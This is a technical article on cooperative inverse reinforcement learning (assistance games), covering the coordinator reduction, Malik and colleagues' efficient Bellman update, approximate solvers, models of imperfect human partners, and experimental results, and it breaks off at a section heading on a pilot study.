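# Solving Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning Games: The Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update and What Followed

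## The game and the cost of its first solution method, to 2016

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a mathematical model of a human and a robot working towards a goal that only the human knows. The model is a game in which both players share one reward function, and the robot has to work out what earns the reward from the human's behaviour while it is already helping. Researchers also call such games assistance games. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proposed the model in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* as a formal version of the value alignment problem, the problem of building a machine that pursues what people actually want even though they often misstate it.

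The name comes from inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an older technique in which a program observes someone's behaviour, assumes it is close to optimal, and infers the reward function behind it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two faults in using IRL for alignment. The first is that a robot that watched a person make coffee every morning and adopted the inferred reward as its own would want coffee for itself, when it should want the person to have coffee. This is easy to repair by making the human's reward the robot's objective. The second fault is more fundamental. IRL assumes an expert who acts as if nobody were learning, but a person who wants a robot to take over making the coffee would also show it where the spare supplies are, even if that isn't an efficient way to make one cup. In a CIRL game the human has a reason to teach, because the human does better when the robot knows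 more.

### The cooking task

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses a kitchen with bread, meat and tomatoes as its running example. The human wants either a sandwich (two units of bread, one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat, two of tomatoes). At every time step, each player prepares one unit of any ingredient or does nothing. Both receive a reward of 1 if they complete the recipe the human wanted, and 0 otherwise. The human cannot tell the robot which recipe to make, a restriction that represents the difficulty people have in specifying their goals. Both recipes need bread and meat, so the robot can help before it knows which one the human wants.

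Formally, a CIRL game is a tuple ⟨X, {A^H, A^R}, T, {Θ, r}, P₀, γ⟩:

- X is the set of world states x (in the kitchen, how much of each ingredient is ready).
- A^H and A^R are the sets of actions open to the human and the robot.
- T(x′ | x, a^H, a^R) is the probability that the next world state is x′, given the present one and both actions.
- Θ is the set of possible reward parameters. Each θ in Θ is one possible goal, here a recipe.
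- r(x, a^H, a^R; θ) is the reward that both players receive.
- P₀ is the probability distribution from which chance draws the first world state and θ.
- γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards.

The goal parameter θ is drawn once from the distribution P₀ and stays fixed. Both players know P₀, but only the human observes θ. At each step, both players observe the world state, choose their actions, and then observe each other's action. The robot's policy can depend only on past states and actions, so it cannot infer the goal from its own reward.

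The goal is to compute an optimal policy pair, one policy for each player, that together earn the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that finding this pair is not the same as "solving" the game in practice. The pair is the best the two players could do if they agreed on everything before the human saw θ, but real people and robots make no such agreement.

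The players can also miss the best joint result even when each responds as well as possible to the other. Hadfield-Menell (2021) proves this in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* with a game in which the human first demonstrates a route in a place where lava makes no difference, and the robot must later choose whether to enter terrain with lava. One type of human likes lava and another dislikes it equally. Several demonstration routes are equally good for both types. If the human picks among them at random, the robot learns nothing about lava and might as well guess. If the robot guesses, the human has no reason to pick more carefully, so neither can do better by changing strategy alone. They would earn more if one route meant "likes lava" and another meant "dislikes it". The opposite code would work just as well, so the players need to agree on which one to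 use.

### Planning for one agent with an incomplete view

If the human ignores the robot and chooses each action based on the recipe and the ingredients already prepared, the human is part of the environment and the robot faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). A POMDP models one agent acting in a world whose full state it cannot see. It consists of states, actions, observations, a reward function, a discount factor, and probabilities for how actions change the state and what the agent then observes. In the kitchen, the full state s = (x, θ) includes the recipe, and the robot's observations are the human's actions.

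The robot cannot see the state s, so it keeps a belief b, which assigns a probability to each possible state, and updates it by Bayes' rule after every action and observation. Kaelbling et al. (1998), the standard account of POMDPs, explains that the agent needs no other memory, because once it has the correct belief, its history contains no more information about the current state.

A conditional plan σ = (a, v) consists of an action a to take now and a mapping v from each possible observation z to the plan v(z) to follow next. In Hadfield-Menell's plan for the kitchen example, the robot starts by preparing bread. If the human also prepares bread, the dish must be a sandwich, and the robot adds the meat. If the human prepares tomatoes, the dish must be soup, and the robot adds meat while the human adds a second portion of tomatoes. If the human prepares meat, the robot has to guess, because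 both dishes need meat.

The α-vector of a plan lists what the plan is worth in each state:

```
α_σ(s) = r(s) + γ · Σ_s′ Σ_z P(s′, z | s, a) · α_v(z)(s′)
```

Here r(s) is the reward in state s, assuming reward depends only on the state. P(s′, z | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′ and observing z after taking action a in state s, and α_v(z)(s′) is the value in s′ of the plan that follows observation z. The sums run over all next states and observations. For a robot with belief b, the plan's value is Σ_s b(s) · α_σ(s), the average of the list weighted by that belief.

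Value iteration applies this formula backwards from the last time step. It builds the one-step plans, keeps only those that are best at some belief, then builds every two-step plan whose branches are plans it kept, and so on. Each building step is called a Bellman update, or backup. Kaelbling and co-authors calculate that the simplest version must generate |A| · |V|^|Z| plans in each update before it can discard any, where |A| is the number of actions, |V| the number of plans kept from the previous update and |Z| the number of observations. The work in each update is therefore proportional to the number of actions.

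### Why a second planner makes things harder

A human who ignores the robot forgoes reward. In the kitchen, a human who always began with bread for a sandwich and tomatoes for soup would let the pair finish in two rounds every time, with no guessing. Sometimes the human should even give up some immediate reward in order to be understood. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, after which the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, with θ equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. At θ = 0.49 the human's best immediate choice is two staples, worth 1.02, compared with 1 for one of each. But making one of each leads the robot to make 50 of each, worth 50, rather than 90 staples, worth 45.9, so the human gives up 0.02 at first and gains 4.1 later.

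The human's best action depends on how the robot will interpret it, and that interpretation depends on how the human chooses actions, so the human cannot be modeled as part of a fixed environment. The general model for this situation is the decentralized POMDP (Dec-POMDP), in which several agents share a reward but each acts on its own observations.

*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; first presented in 2000) proved that finite-horizon planning in a Dec-POMDP with two or more agents is complete for nondeterministic exponential time (NEXP). This means it is among the hardest problems for which a computer could check a guessed answer in exponential time. No polynomial-time algorithm for it can exist, and exact methods most likely need doubly exponential time in the worst case. The same problem for a single-agent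 POMDP is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and exact algorithms for it take only exponential time.

Their proof turns a tiling puzzle into a planning problem. The puzzle is to decide whether tiles of given types can fill a huge grid so that all neighbours match. In the planning problem, each of two agents sees one randomly chosen square of the grid and names a tile for it. The agents lose a point if their answers could not belong to the same valid tiling. They can be sure of losing nothing exactly when a valid tiling exists, so finding their best policies solves the puzzle.

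The construction in the hardness proof for Dec-POMDPs depends on each agent seeing something that the other does not. In a CIRL game, both players see the same world and the same actions, and the only private information is θ, which the human knows from the start. CIRL games are Dec-POMDPs, but the proof applies to the general class and leaves open whether CIRL games are easier to solve.

### The coordinator

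The 2016 reduction uses a method from control theory to exploit this asymmetry. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, imagine a coordinator who knows only the information that all the agents share. The coordinator gives each agent a prescription rather than a single action. A prescription is a table listing the action to take for each thing the agent might privately know. Their smallest example has two controllers who share one binary observation, have one private binary observation each, and choose between two actions. A brute-force search has to compare 256 joint strategies. The coordinator can treat the two values of the shared observation separately and compare 16 pairs of tables for each, or 32 in total.

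In a CIRL game, one round under the coordinator goes like this:

1. The coordinator knows the world state and all past actions, but not θ. It has a belief over Θ.
2. It chooses a pair (δ^H, a^R). The first part is a decision rule, a table giving the human's action for each possible goal. The second is an action for the robot, which needs no table because it has no private information.
3. The human looks up the true θ in the table and takes the action δ^H(θ). The robot takes a^R.
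4. The coordinator sees the human's action and rules out every goal for which the table listed a different one. The world moves on according to T.

In the kitchen example, a possible choice is for the human to prepare bread if the goal is a sandwich and tomatoes if it is soup, while the robot prepares bread. A single decision-maker now faces a partly hidden state (x, θ), so the problem is a POMDP with |X| · |Θ| states.

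For the reduction to preserve optimality, the coordinator must be able to match any policy pair, and the two players must be able to match any coordinator. Theorem 1 of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues states only the first half, which by itself would allow the coordinator to do better than any real pair could. The proof was in a supplement, and one reviewer, in the published NIPS reviews of *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), called it wrong or unclear, objecting that the robot cannot simulate a coordinator whose actions include a decision rule for the human. Hadfield-Menell later wrote out an answer. The coordinator's choices depend only on public information, so both players can compute them. The robot then carries out its own part of the choice, and the human applies the decision rule to θ. In the other direction, the coordinator can copy any human policy by specifying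 what it would do for each θ, given the history so far. Nayyar and colleagues had already proved the equivalence in both directions for their more general model, so the result looks secure.

An optimal policy for a POMDP needs only the current belief. The coordinator can see the world state, so its belief is only about θ, and the robot has the same information. There is therefore an optimal pair of policies in which the robot acts on the world state and its belief about θ, and the human acts on both of these and θ itself. In a general Dec-POMDP, the coordinator would also have to track every history of private observations each agent might have, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with time.

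### Counting the coordinator's actions

The saving in states comes at the price of a much longer list of actions. A decision rule assigns one of |A^H| actions to each of |Θ| goals, and every assignment is allowed, so there are |A^H|^|Θ| rules. Any rule can go with any robot action, which makes |A^H|^|Θ| × |A^R| actions in all. For the full kitchen, with three ingredients and the option of waiting, that is 4² × 4 = 64. (The 2021 thesis prints 32, a slip.)

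Increasing the number of recipes makes the game much harder to solve. The table uses a smaller kitchen with two ingredients, so each player has three actions. Its last column gives the number of two-step plans that value iteration generates before any pruning.

| Possible recipes | Decision rules | Coordinator's actions | Two-step plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 27 | 531,441 |
| 4 | 81 | 243 | about 3.5 billion |
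| 6 | 729 | 2,187 | about 23 trillion |

A robot working with a human with fixed habits would have 81 two-step plans in the same kitchen, regardless of the number of recipes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned that the reduced problem "still has a much larger action space" and presented the reduction mainly as a theoretical tool. The reduction also doesn't show that CIRL games are as easy as POMDPs in the formal sense, because the PSPACE result measures difficulty against the size of the written-out problem, and here the list of actions alone is exponentially long in the number of goals. Malik and colleagues removed the exponential factor, |A^H|^|Θ|, in 2018.

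The method also produces a robot policy that is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational, meaning certain to take the optimal action every time, and more computing power would not change this. Malik and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic, since people are known to make poor decisions. Suppose the rule is to reach for bread when the human wants a sandwich and for tomatoes when the human wants soup. If a human who wants soup reaches for the bread by mistake, the coordinator's belief update sets the probability of soup to zero. Reaching for the tomatoes later cannot correct the error, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability from zero.

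## The update that removed the exponential factor, 2017–2018

The coordinator method is slow because it searches over decision rules, the tables that list a human action for every possible goal. Palaniappan, Malik and colleagues addressed this problem in a 2017 workshop paper, *Efficient Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and Malik and colleagues published the full method at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2018. Their central idea is that once the robot has a plan, a short calculation gives the human's best action for each goal, so the planner doesn't have to search for the human's rule.

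### From a search to a maximum

Suppose the robot commits to a conditional plan σ = (a^R, v), so that it follows the human's action a^H with the plan v(a^H). The human knows the full state s = (x, θ), so the value to the human of each possible action is

```
Q_H(s, a^H, σ) = Σ_s′ T(s, a^H, a^R, s′) · α_v(a^H)(s′)
```

Here T(s, a^H, a^R, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′, with the goal unchanged, and α_v(a^H)(s′) is what the robot's follow-up plan is worth in s′. Value iteration has already computed these α-vectors by the time it needs them. A rational human takes the action with the highest Q-value, which gives the modified Bellman update:

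```
α_σ(s) = r(s) + γ · max_a^H Σ_s′ T(s, a^H, a^R, s′) · α_v(a^H)(s′)
```

The ordinary update sums over observations whose probabilities are known in advance, while the new update instead takes a maximum over the human's actions. Hadfield-Menell gives a slightly more general version with the reward inside the maximum, so the reward can depend on the players' actions as well as the state.

The human is still a strategic player in this calculation, because a different robot plan produces different Q-values and so different human behaviour. The planner can nevertheless treat each goal separately. If b(θ) is the probability of goal θ and δ is a decision rule, then for a fixed robot plan

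```
max_δ Σ_θ b(θ) · Q_H(θ, δ(θ)) = Σ_θ b(θ) · max_a^H Q_H(θ, a^H)
```

The equation leaves out x and σ for brevity. The entry δ(θ) affects only the term for θ, so choosing the best entry for each goal produces the best table. The left side ranges over |A^H|^|Θ| tables, while the right side needs only |A^H| numbers for each of the |Θ| goals.

A small kitchen example shows the difference. The human adds either bread or tomato, and then the robot adds one or the other. A sandwich needs bread twice, and soup needs one of each. The two dishes are equally likely to be the goal, and the pair earns 1 for making the right one and 0 otherwise. The robot has four plans, since it can respond in two ways to each of the human's two actions. The table lists what each plan earns when the human responds to it as well as possible.

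| Robot's plan | Human wants a sandwich | Human wants soup | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always add bread | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always add tomato | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Add what the human added | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Add what the human did not add | 0 | 1 | ½ |

"Always add bread" works for both goals, because a human who wants soup can see that the robot will add the bread and so adds tomato. The robot completes either dish without reacting to the human.

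The old method would pair each of the robot's four plans with each of the four decision rules and compare the 16 pairs. The new method also looks up 16 numbers (four plans × two goals × two human actions), so it saves little work in a game this small. With ten goals, the old method would have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 decision rules and 4,096 pairs to compare, while the new method would need 80 lookups.

### Why the result is still optimal

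Malik and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that value iteration with the modified update computes an optimal robot policy for any CIRL game. In a one-paragraph proof, they show that the α-vectors give the human's true Q-values, so the maximum always selects the human's best action and the algorithm never discards the best policy.

As Hadfield-Menell later pointed out, this depends on the α-vector of a robot plan also being the human's value function for that plan. The two are the same because the human sees the whole state, so the human's belief puts all its weight on the true state. This does not hold in a general Dec-POMDP, where an agent who cannot see the whole state has to average the α-vector over its own belief.

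Exact value iteration finds the best joint result because it works out the human's best response to every robot plan before choosing a plan, and the best pair must be among those it compares. This avoids the problem in the lava game, where two players can each respond perfectly to the other and still miss the best joint result.

Pruning is harmless when the human is rational, even though changing the robot's follow-up plans could change what the human does earlier. Suppose the optimal plan used a discarded follow-up. The algorithm kept another follow-up that is at least as good at the belief the robot would then hold. If the robot switches to it, the human does no worse under the old decision rule, and a rational human would change that rule only to do better.

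The update also requires the human to know the robot's plan, including the action it is about to take. This knowledge is part of the prior agreement that an optimal policy pair already assumes.

### What the update saves and what it leaves

According to Theorem 2, the new update cuts the time and memory needed for one step of value iteration by a factor of |A^H|^|Θ|. In the proof, the time and memory for a step are proportional to the number of actions, which falls from |A^H|^|Θ| × |A^R| to |A^R|. Elsewhere in the paper, Malik and colleagues describe POMDP algorithms as exponential in the number of actions, and the same description appears in the 2021 thesis. The proof is correct on this point, because the standard count of |A| · |V|^|Z| plans per update is proportional to the number of actions and exponential in the number of observations.

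In a CIRL game the robot's observations are the human's actions, and the new update does nothing about that exponent. To build a plan, the algorithm chooses a robot action and then a follow-up for each thing the human might do. If Γ is the set of available follow-up plans, each step has

```
|A^R| × |Γ|^|A^H|
```

candidates. The next table counts them for three actions each and two recipes, assuming that neither method discards any plans along the way.

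| Steps back from the end | Old update | New update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 3 |
| 2 | 531,441 | 81 |
| 3 | about 4 × 10¹⁸ | 1,594,323 |

The reduction compounds because a shorter list of plans at one step leaves fewer combinations to build at the next. It grows from a factor of 9 at the first step to 6,561 at the second and about 2.5 trillion at the third. But the entries in the new column also grow very quickly, and they depend heavily on the number of actions. If each player had four actions instead of three, the third entry would be about 4.4 trillion.

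Adding recipes does not change the numbers in the new column, but it lengthens every α-vector. It can also increase the number of plans that survive pruning, because with more goals there are more beliefs at which a different plan might be best. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) had already pointed out in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, when discussing a closely related update, that POMDPs are still PSPACE-complete, so turning the game into something like a POMDP does not make it tractable in general.

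Malik and colleagues timed exact value iteration with both updates on the cooking task. With two ingredients, and so three actions for each player, they got these results:

| Recipes | Old update (seconds) | New update (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.448 | 0.071 |
| 3 | 394.546 | 0.111 |
| 4 | out of memory | 0.158 |
| 5 | out of memory | 0.219 |
| 6 | out of memory | 0.307 |

On a computer with 16 GB of memory, the measured speed-ups are about 63-fold at two recipes and 3,550-fold at three. These are far larger than the factors of 9 and 27 that Theorem 2 gives for a single step, probably because the savings compound over several steps. From two recipes to six, the number of decision rules rises 81-fold, while the new method's running time rises a little over fourfold.

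Adding an ingredient increases computation time much more than adding a recipe, as the formula for candidate plans would suggest. With three ingredients, the old method failed to finish within two hours. The new one took five seconds, up from a tenth of a second with two ingredients.

The comparison is with a standard solver applied directly to the coordinator's problem, the least favourable way to use the 2016 reduction. Other Dec-POMDP planners also discard unpromising strategies for the other players. Malik and colleagues discuss two, from 2004 and 2009, but do not time them. They argue that those methods prune by heuristics and cannot guarantee an exponential saving. They also point to planners that use the visible part of the state, here the ingredients on the counter, to work with smaller beliefs. That technique is independent of their update, so a solver could use both.

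### Point-based value iteration

For larger games, the researchers used approximate solvers. Point-based value iteration (PBVI), which Pineau and colleagues introduced in 2003, finds a good α-vector for each belief in a sample, rather than the best plan for every possible belief. It then simulates the game forwards to find new beliefs and adds those that are far from the ones already in the sample. At each belief, PBVI picks the best follow-up plan for each observation separately and adds up the results, so it doesn't have to build every combination of follow-up plans.

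The adapted version computes the human's Q-values during each backup and uses them to set the probability of each human action. Theorem 3 bounds its error:

```
error ≤ (R_max − R_min) · ε_B / (1 − γ)²
```

R_max and R_min are the largest and smallest possible rewards, and ε_B is the greatest distance from any belief the robot could reach to the nearest belief in the sample. The error therefore shrinks as the sample covers the space of beliefs more densely.

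The published backup formula has a problem. PBVI can choose the follow-up to each observation separately only because those choices do not affect the probability of each observation. A strategic human compares the follow-ups for all available actions before picking one, so the probability of each observed action does depend on those choices.

Suppose the robot is certain that the human wants soup, and the human adds one ingredient now and the robot adds the other next. The human should add bread if the robot is going to add tomato, and tomato if the robot is going to add bread. The formula evaluates the human's adding bread under the first assumption and adding tomato under the second, gives each action a probability of 1, and sums the results. Ignoring discounting, the total is 2, but the highest possible reward in the game is 1.

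An implementation can avoid this by fixing the follow-ups to all the human's actions together, but then it again has to handle |Γ|^|A^H| combinations, which PBVI was meant to avoid. The proof of Theorem 3 does not resolve the problem, because it treats the follow-up vector as a fixed part of the state when the robot is choosing it. With a rational human, the bound still holds for any version that performs each backup exactly at the sampled beliefs, because the coordinator's problem is an ordinary POMDP and the original PBVI bound covers it.

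The experiments suggest that the code worked better than the formula. Each version of PBVI had an hour of computing time. With three or four ingredients, both reached the highest possible value, 0.9025, which is what a reward of 1 would be worth two steps away with a discount factor of 0.95 (0.95²). With five ingredients, standard PBVI found a plan worth 0, while the adapted version reached 0.9025 with five, six and seven.

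In a separate test with four recipes, the adapted version scored 0.67875 and the standard one 0.45125. The standard version's score is exactly half the maximum, so it had probably found a way to complete two of the four recipes. The adapted version's score is close to three-quarters of the maximum, so it had probably found a way to complete three. An hour was not enough for the adapted version to solve this game completely.

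### Monte Carlo tree search

The other approximate solver, POMCP, which Silver and Veness published in 2010, plans by playing out thousands of simulated games. It stores the results in a tree whose branches are possible histories of actions and observations. It copes badly with the coordinator's long list of actions, since every action adds a branch at every node. The adapted version gives the robot only its own |A^R| actions and keeps separate value estimates for the human under each goal. One simulation runs as follows:

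1. The program draws a goal θ, and the rest of the state, from the robot's current belief.
2. At each node, it picks the robot action with the highest total of average return so far and an exploration bonus. The bonus is c · √(log N(h) / N(h, a^R)), where N(h) counts visits to the history h, N(h, a^R) counts how often the robot took that action there, and c is a constant. Actions that the program has rarely tried get a larger bonus.
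3. It picks the human's action in the same way, from the estimates for that particular θ.
4. When it reaches a history that is not yet in the tree, it plays random actions for both sides to the end of the game.
5. It uses the total discounted reward to update the averages along the path.

According to Theorem 4, with suitable exploration, the estimated value of each history converges to the optimal value, with a bias that shrinks in proportion to log N(h) / N(h). In the proof, the program tries every human action infinitely often, so its estimates converge to the human's true Q-values. The robot's problem is then an ordinary POMDP, so Silver and Veness's convergence theorem applies.

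The weak point is the phrase "true Q-values". An action's value to the human depends on how the robot will respond to it, and the robot is still learning how to respond by watching the simulated human. Unlimited visits make each average reliable for the partner's behaviour during those visits, but don't guarantee that this behaviour was optimal.

Two learners can therefore get stuck in a convention that is much worse than another available to them. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives an example with only two actions, in which two players with identical rewards earn 0 if both choose action 0 and K if both choose action 1. If only one chooses action 1, both lose P. When both are playing 0, neither gains by switching alone, however large K is. A player who occasionally tries action 1 will mostly meet a partner playing 0 and learn that action 1 is bad.

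The lava game shows that CIRL games can contain traps of this general kind. Exact value iteration escapes them because it compares complete robot plans, whereas adapted POMCP adjusts both players' choices a little at a time. Theorem 4's proof does not show that this search escapes the traps, so it does not establish the theorem, though the theorem might still be true for some exploration schedule.

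A second gap comes from the original tree-search theory. In *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Shah (2019) pointed out that the standard convergence proof for UCT, the search rule inside POMCP, is incomplete, and proved convergence for a variant whose exploration bonus is polynomial rather than logarithmic. According to *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), the objection is that the old proof assumed a kind of independence that does not hold in practice. Adapted POMCP uses the logarithmic bonus, so it has the same gap. Changing the bonus would probably close this gap, but would not by itself stop two learners from settling on a poor convention.

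Malik and colleagues left the longer games out of their small study with human participants because only POMCP could solve them, and they had no guarantee that its solutions would be optimal or even of similar quality from run to run.

The researchers compared adapted POMCP with standard POMCP and with FV-POMCP, a variant for teams whose members can all see each other's actions. With two recipes and 30,000 simulations, adapted POMCP achieved the highest value at every number of ingredients. Standard POMCP did poorly beyond four ingredients, FV-POMCP's results varied widely, and only adapted POMCP solved the game with six or seven ingredients. In a longer run of up to 500,000 simulations on the six-ingredient game, it also converged faster than the other two. The largest game the researchers solved had around 10¹⁰ states.

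The evidence is weaker for larger numbers of recipes. With four recipes and four ingredients, adapted POMCP averaged 0.631 ± 0.221, compared with 0.511 ± 0.124 for FV-POMCP and 0.429 ± 0.183 for standard POMCP. The methods rank as expected, but the ranges overlap so much that these figures only weakly support a difference between the first two.

The last test switched to a cooperative version of RockSample, a standard POMDP problem about a Mars rover. A human and a rover take turns driving across a 5 × 5 grid with four rocks. The human knows how scientifically valuable each type of rock is, but the rover does not. Each action is a sequence of steps, so the number of possible actions grows quickly with the number of steps allowed per turn. The rover has 5 possible actions if it can take one step per turn and 13 if it can take up to two.

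Once the rover could take more than one step per turn, standard POMCP and FV-POMCP used up the 16 GB of memory almost immediately. The adapted version handled two steps each within two hours. The researchers call the policy it found optimal, but they had no exact solution to check it against, so the claim depends on Theorem 4.

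## Allowing for imperfect humans, and what the solutions looked like, 2017–2019

The maximum in the 2018 update assumes that the human never makes a mistake. Fisac and colleagues had dropped that assumption a year earlier, using a model of teaching from cognitive science. Their human is Boltzmann-rational and takes each action with probability proportional to exp(β · Q), where Q is the value the human and robot can expect after that action. When β is near 0, the human chooses almost at random, and as β grows, the human approaches perfect rationality.

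The calculation is circular, because the human's choice and the robot's interpretation of it depend on each other. Fisac and colleagues look for a solution in which the two agree at every step, working backwards from the end of the game. They assume the human sees the robot's current action before choosing, since people can often predict a robot's move from its beginning. They also assume the human can work out the robot's belief, and treat errors in that estimate as part of the noise.

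As in the lava game, there can be several consistent solutions, each with its own code.

The researchers tried the method in a kitchen with spinach, tomatoes and bread. In one example, the human wants soup, but the robot starts by believing the goal is salad. On the second turn, the human waits. A human who wanted salad and was trying to be understood would have added spinach, so a pragmatic robot concludes the goal is soup. A robot using ordinary IRL sees the same actions but never works out the goal.

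With four recipes, all equally likely at the start, the pairs prepared the right dish this often:

| Human's rationality | IRL pair | CIRL pair |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

### The generalized update

Malik and colleagues extended their own update to imperfect humans by replacing the maximum with a weighted average:

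```
α_σ(s) = r(s) + γ · Σ_a^H π_H(a^H | Q_H) · Q_H(s, a^H, σ)
```

Here π_H(a^H | Q_H) is the probability that the human takes action a^H, given the Q-values of all the available actions. Any rule that turns Q-values into probabilities works, so the human could be Boltzmann-rational, for example, or could usually take the best action and occasionally pick one at random. An update takes the same amount of computation as in the rational case.

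This version also avoids the circular calculation, because the planner computes the Q-values from the robot's plan without first working out how the robot will interpret the human's actions. The α-vectors of the follow-up plans reflect the human's later mistakes, so the modeled human allows for their own future errors.

The robot has to know the rule π_H, including the value of β, and the human still has to know the robot's plan. A human who misjudges what the robot will do acts on different Q-values, and the update doesn't model that kind of mistake.

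It is hard to say in general how much harm a wrong human model does. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved that when actions are continuous, a robot that learns by watching a human can infer a badly wrong reward even if the human behaves almost exactly as the model predicts. The proof uses a contrived human whose behaviour departs from the model at exactly the actions the robot observed. If the log-probability of each action is strongly concave in the reward parameters, the expected squared error in the inferred parameters is at most a constant times the average divergence between the model and the real behaviour. Small errors in the model then cause only small errors in the reward, a pattern the researchers also found in simulations and in data from people playing a lunar-landing game.

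An error in β alone may do little harm to inference. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that a learner that assumes a Boltzmann-rational human can have the wrong β and still infer a reward that ranks policies correctly. If the learner instead assumes a perfectly optimal human, any error in that model can lead it to infer a reward that ranks policies incorrectly.

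### When discarding plans goes wrong

Malik and colleagues say that the generalized update lets value iteration find an optimal policy for a robot with an imperfect partner. Their proof of Theorem 1 covers only a rational partner, because it relies on the maximum. A short calculation shows that this gap matters.

Suppose β = 5 and the human has two actions, worth 1 and 0. The human takes the better one with probability e⁵/(e⁵ + 1), so the average value is 0.993. If the worse action is instead worth 0.5, each mistake loses less value, but the average still falls to 0.962 because the human makes mistakes much more often, taking the better action with probability only 0.924.

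These numbers could come from a game in which the human presses one of two buttons. Pressing the right button earns 1. If the human presses the wrong one, the robot can repair half the damage, for a reward of 0.5, or do nothing, for a reward of 0. Once the human has made the mistake, repairing it is better, so value iteration discards the plan of doing nothing. But the pair earns 0.993 on average if the human knows that the robot will do nothing, and 0.962 if the human expects a repair, so the discarded plan was part of the best one.

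The robot in this game gains by committing to a response that it would later want to change. This can't happen with a rational human, who presses the right button either way, and it doesn't always happen with a noisy one. A small increase in an action's value lowers the Boltzmann average only if that value is more than 1/β below the average. At β = 1, promising the repair raises the average from 0.731 to 0.811.

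Value iteration would still find the best committed plan if it never discarded any plans, but the list would soon become unmanageable. Fisac and colleagues' method gives 0.962 in the button game because their robot chooses its best action afresh at every step. That may be more realistic, since a person who has watched a robot repair earlier mistakes has little reason to believe it will refuse to repair the next one.

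Game theorists have found the same effect between opponents. In *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games*, Milec, Černý and colleagues (2020) studied a rational player who commits to a strategy against a Boltzmann-rational one. The best commitment can include actions that are worse than an alternative whatever the opponent does, because they change which mistakes the opponent makes. Finding the best commitment in a game with several moves is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. Their examples are zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, so the hardness result does not carry over directly to CIRL games.

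Boltzmann averages also cause problems for a single planner. *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi and Littman, 2016) shows that the average can magnify differences between value estimates, and gives a two-state problem in which value iteration has two stable answers. This magnification also undermines the error bound for adapted PBVI when the human is noisy, because the proof needs every update to shrink such differences. The paper proposes another formula, mellowmax, which never falls when one of the values rises. However, a CIRL planner can use mellowmax only if it describes how the human actually behaves.

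### Waiting as a signal

The faster solver let Malik and colleagues examine optimal solutions to larger games. In the three-ingredient kitchen, they compared a CIRL pair with an IRL pair, in which the human plans as if working alone and the robot makes the best use it can of what it observes. The CIRL pair always prepared the right dish, while the IRL pair failed up to half the time.

In the game with two recipes, the robot begins by preparing meat. The human in the IRL pair picks at random among the ingredients that suit the desired dish. Most of these suit both dishes, so the robot often remains unsure which one the human wants. The human in the CIRL pair prepares tomatoes if the desired dish is soup and does nothing if it is a sandwich. Doing nothing makes no progress on the sandwich and only serves to signal which dish the human wants.

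Malik and colleagues explain that adding an ingredient would be more likely to confuse the robot. But using bread to signal a sandwich and tomatoes to signal soup would be simpler and work just as well, so the solver seems to have found one of several equally good codes. A person who wants a sandwich would probably reach for the bread, and the optimal solution doesn't guarantee that the robot would respond sensibly.

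### Changing the human and the robot separately

The comparison between the pairs changes both the human's behaviour and the robot's model, so it can't show which matters more. Another experiment varied them independently, using three ingredients and four recipes. The simulated human was either pedagogic, choosing actions as in the CIRL solution, or solitary, choosing them as in IRL. Each type came in a rational and a Boltzmann-rational version, and the researchers trained four robots, each to expect one of these four humans. The table gives the proportion of games in which the pair made the right dish.

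| Actual human | Robot expects pedagogic, rational | Robot expects pedagogic, Boltzmann | Robot expects solitary, rational | Robot expects solitary, Boltzmann | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic, rational | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Pedagogic, Boltzmann | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Solitary, rational | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Solitary, Boltzmann | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.41 |

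Most of the gain came from the human's teaching. A robot that expected a rational, solitary human made the right dish every time when its partner was teaching it, just as the pragmatic robots did. These three robots averaged almost the same across all four humans, between 0.76 and 0.77. Only the robot that expected a solitary, error-prone human did noticeably worse, at 0.66, although it was the best partner for that kind of human.

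Small differences in the table probably mean little. When paired with the rational, solitary human, the robot with the correct model of that human scored 0.70, while a robot with the wrong model scored 0.74. This should not happen if the robot with the correct model is responding optimally.

Malik and colleagues repeated the test with 20 kinds of human behaviour. These included different amounts of noise and a bias towards waiting, which they created by giving the human an extra reward of 0.25 for every wait. Pairs with a pedagogic human again succeeded much more often, and the human's other faults harmed them less.

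### A pilot study with 12 people

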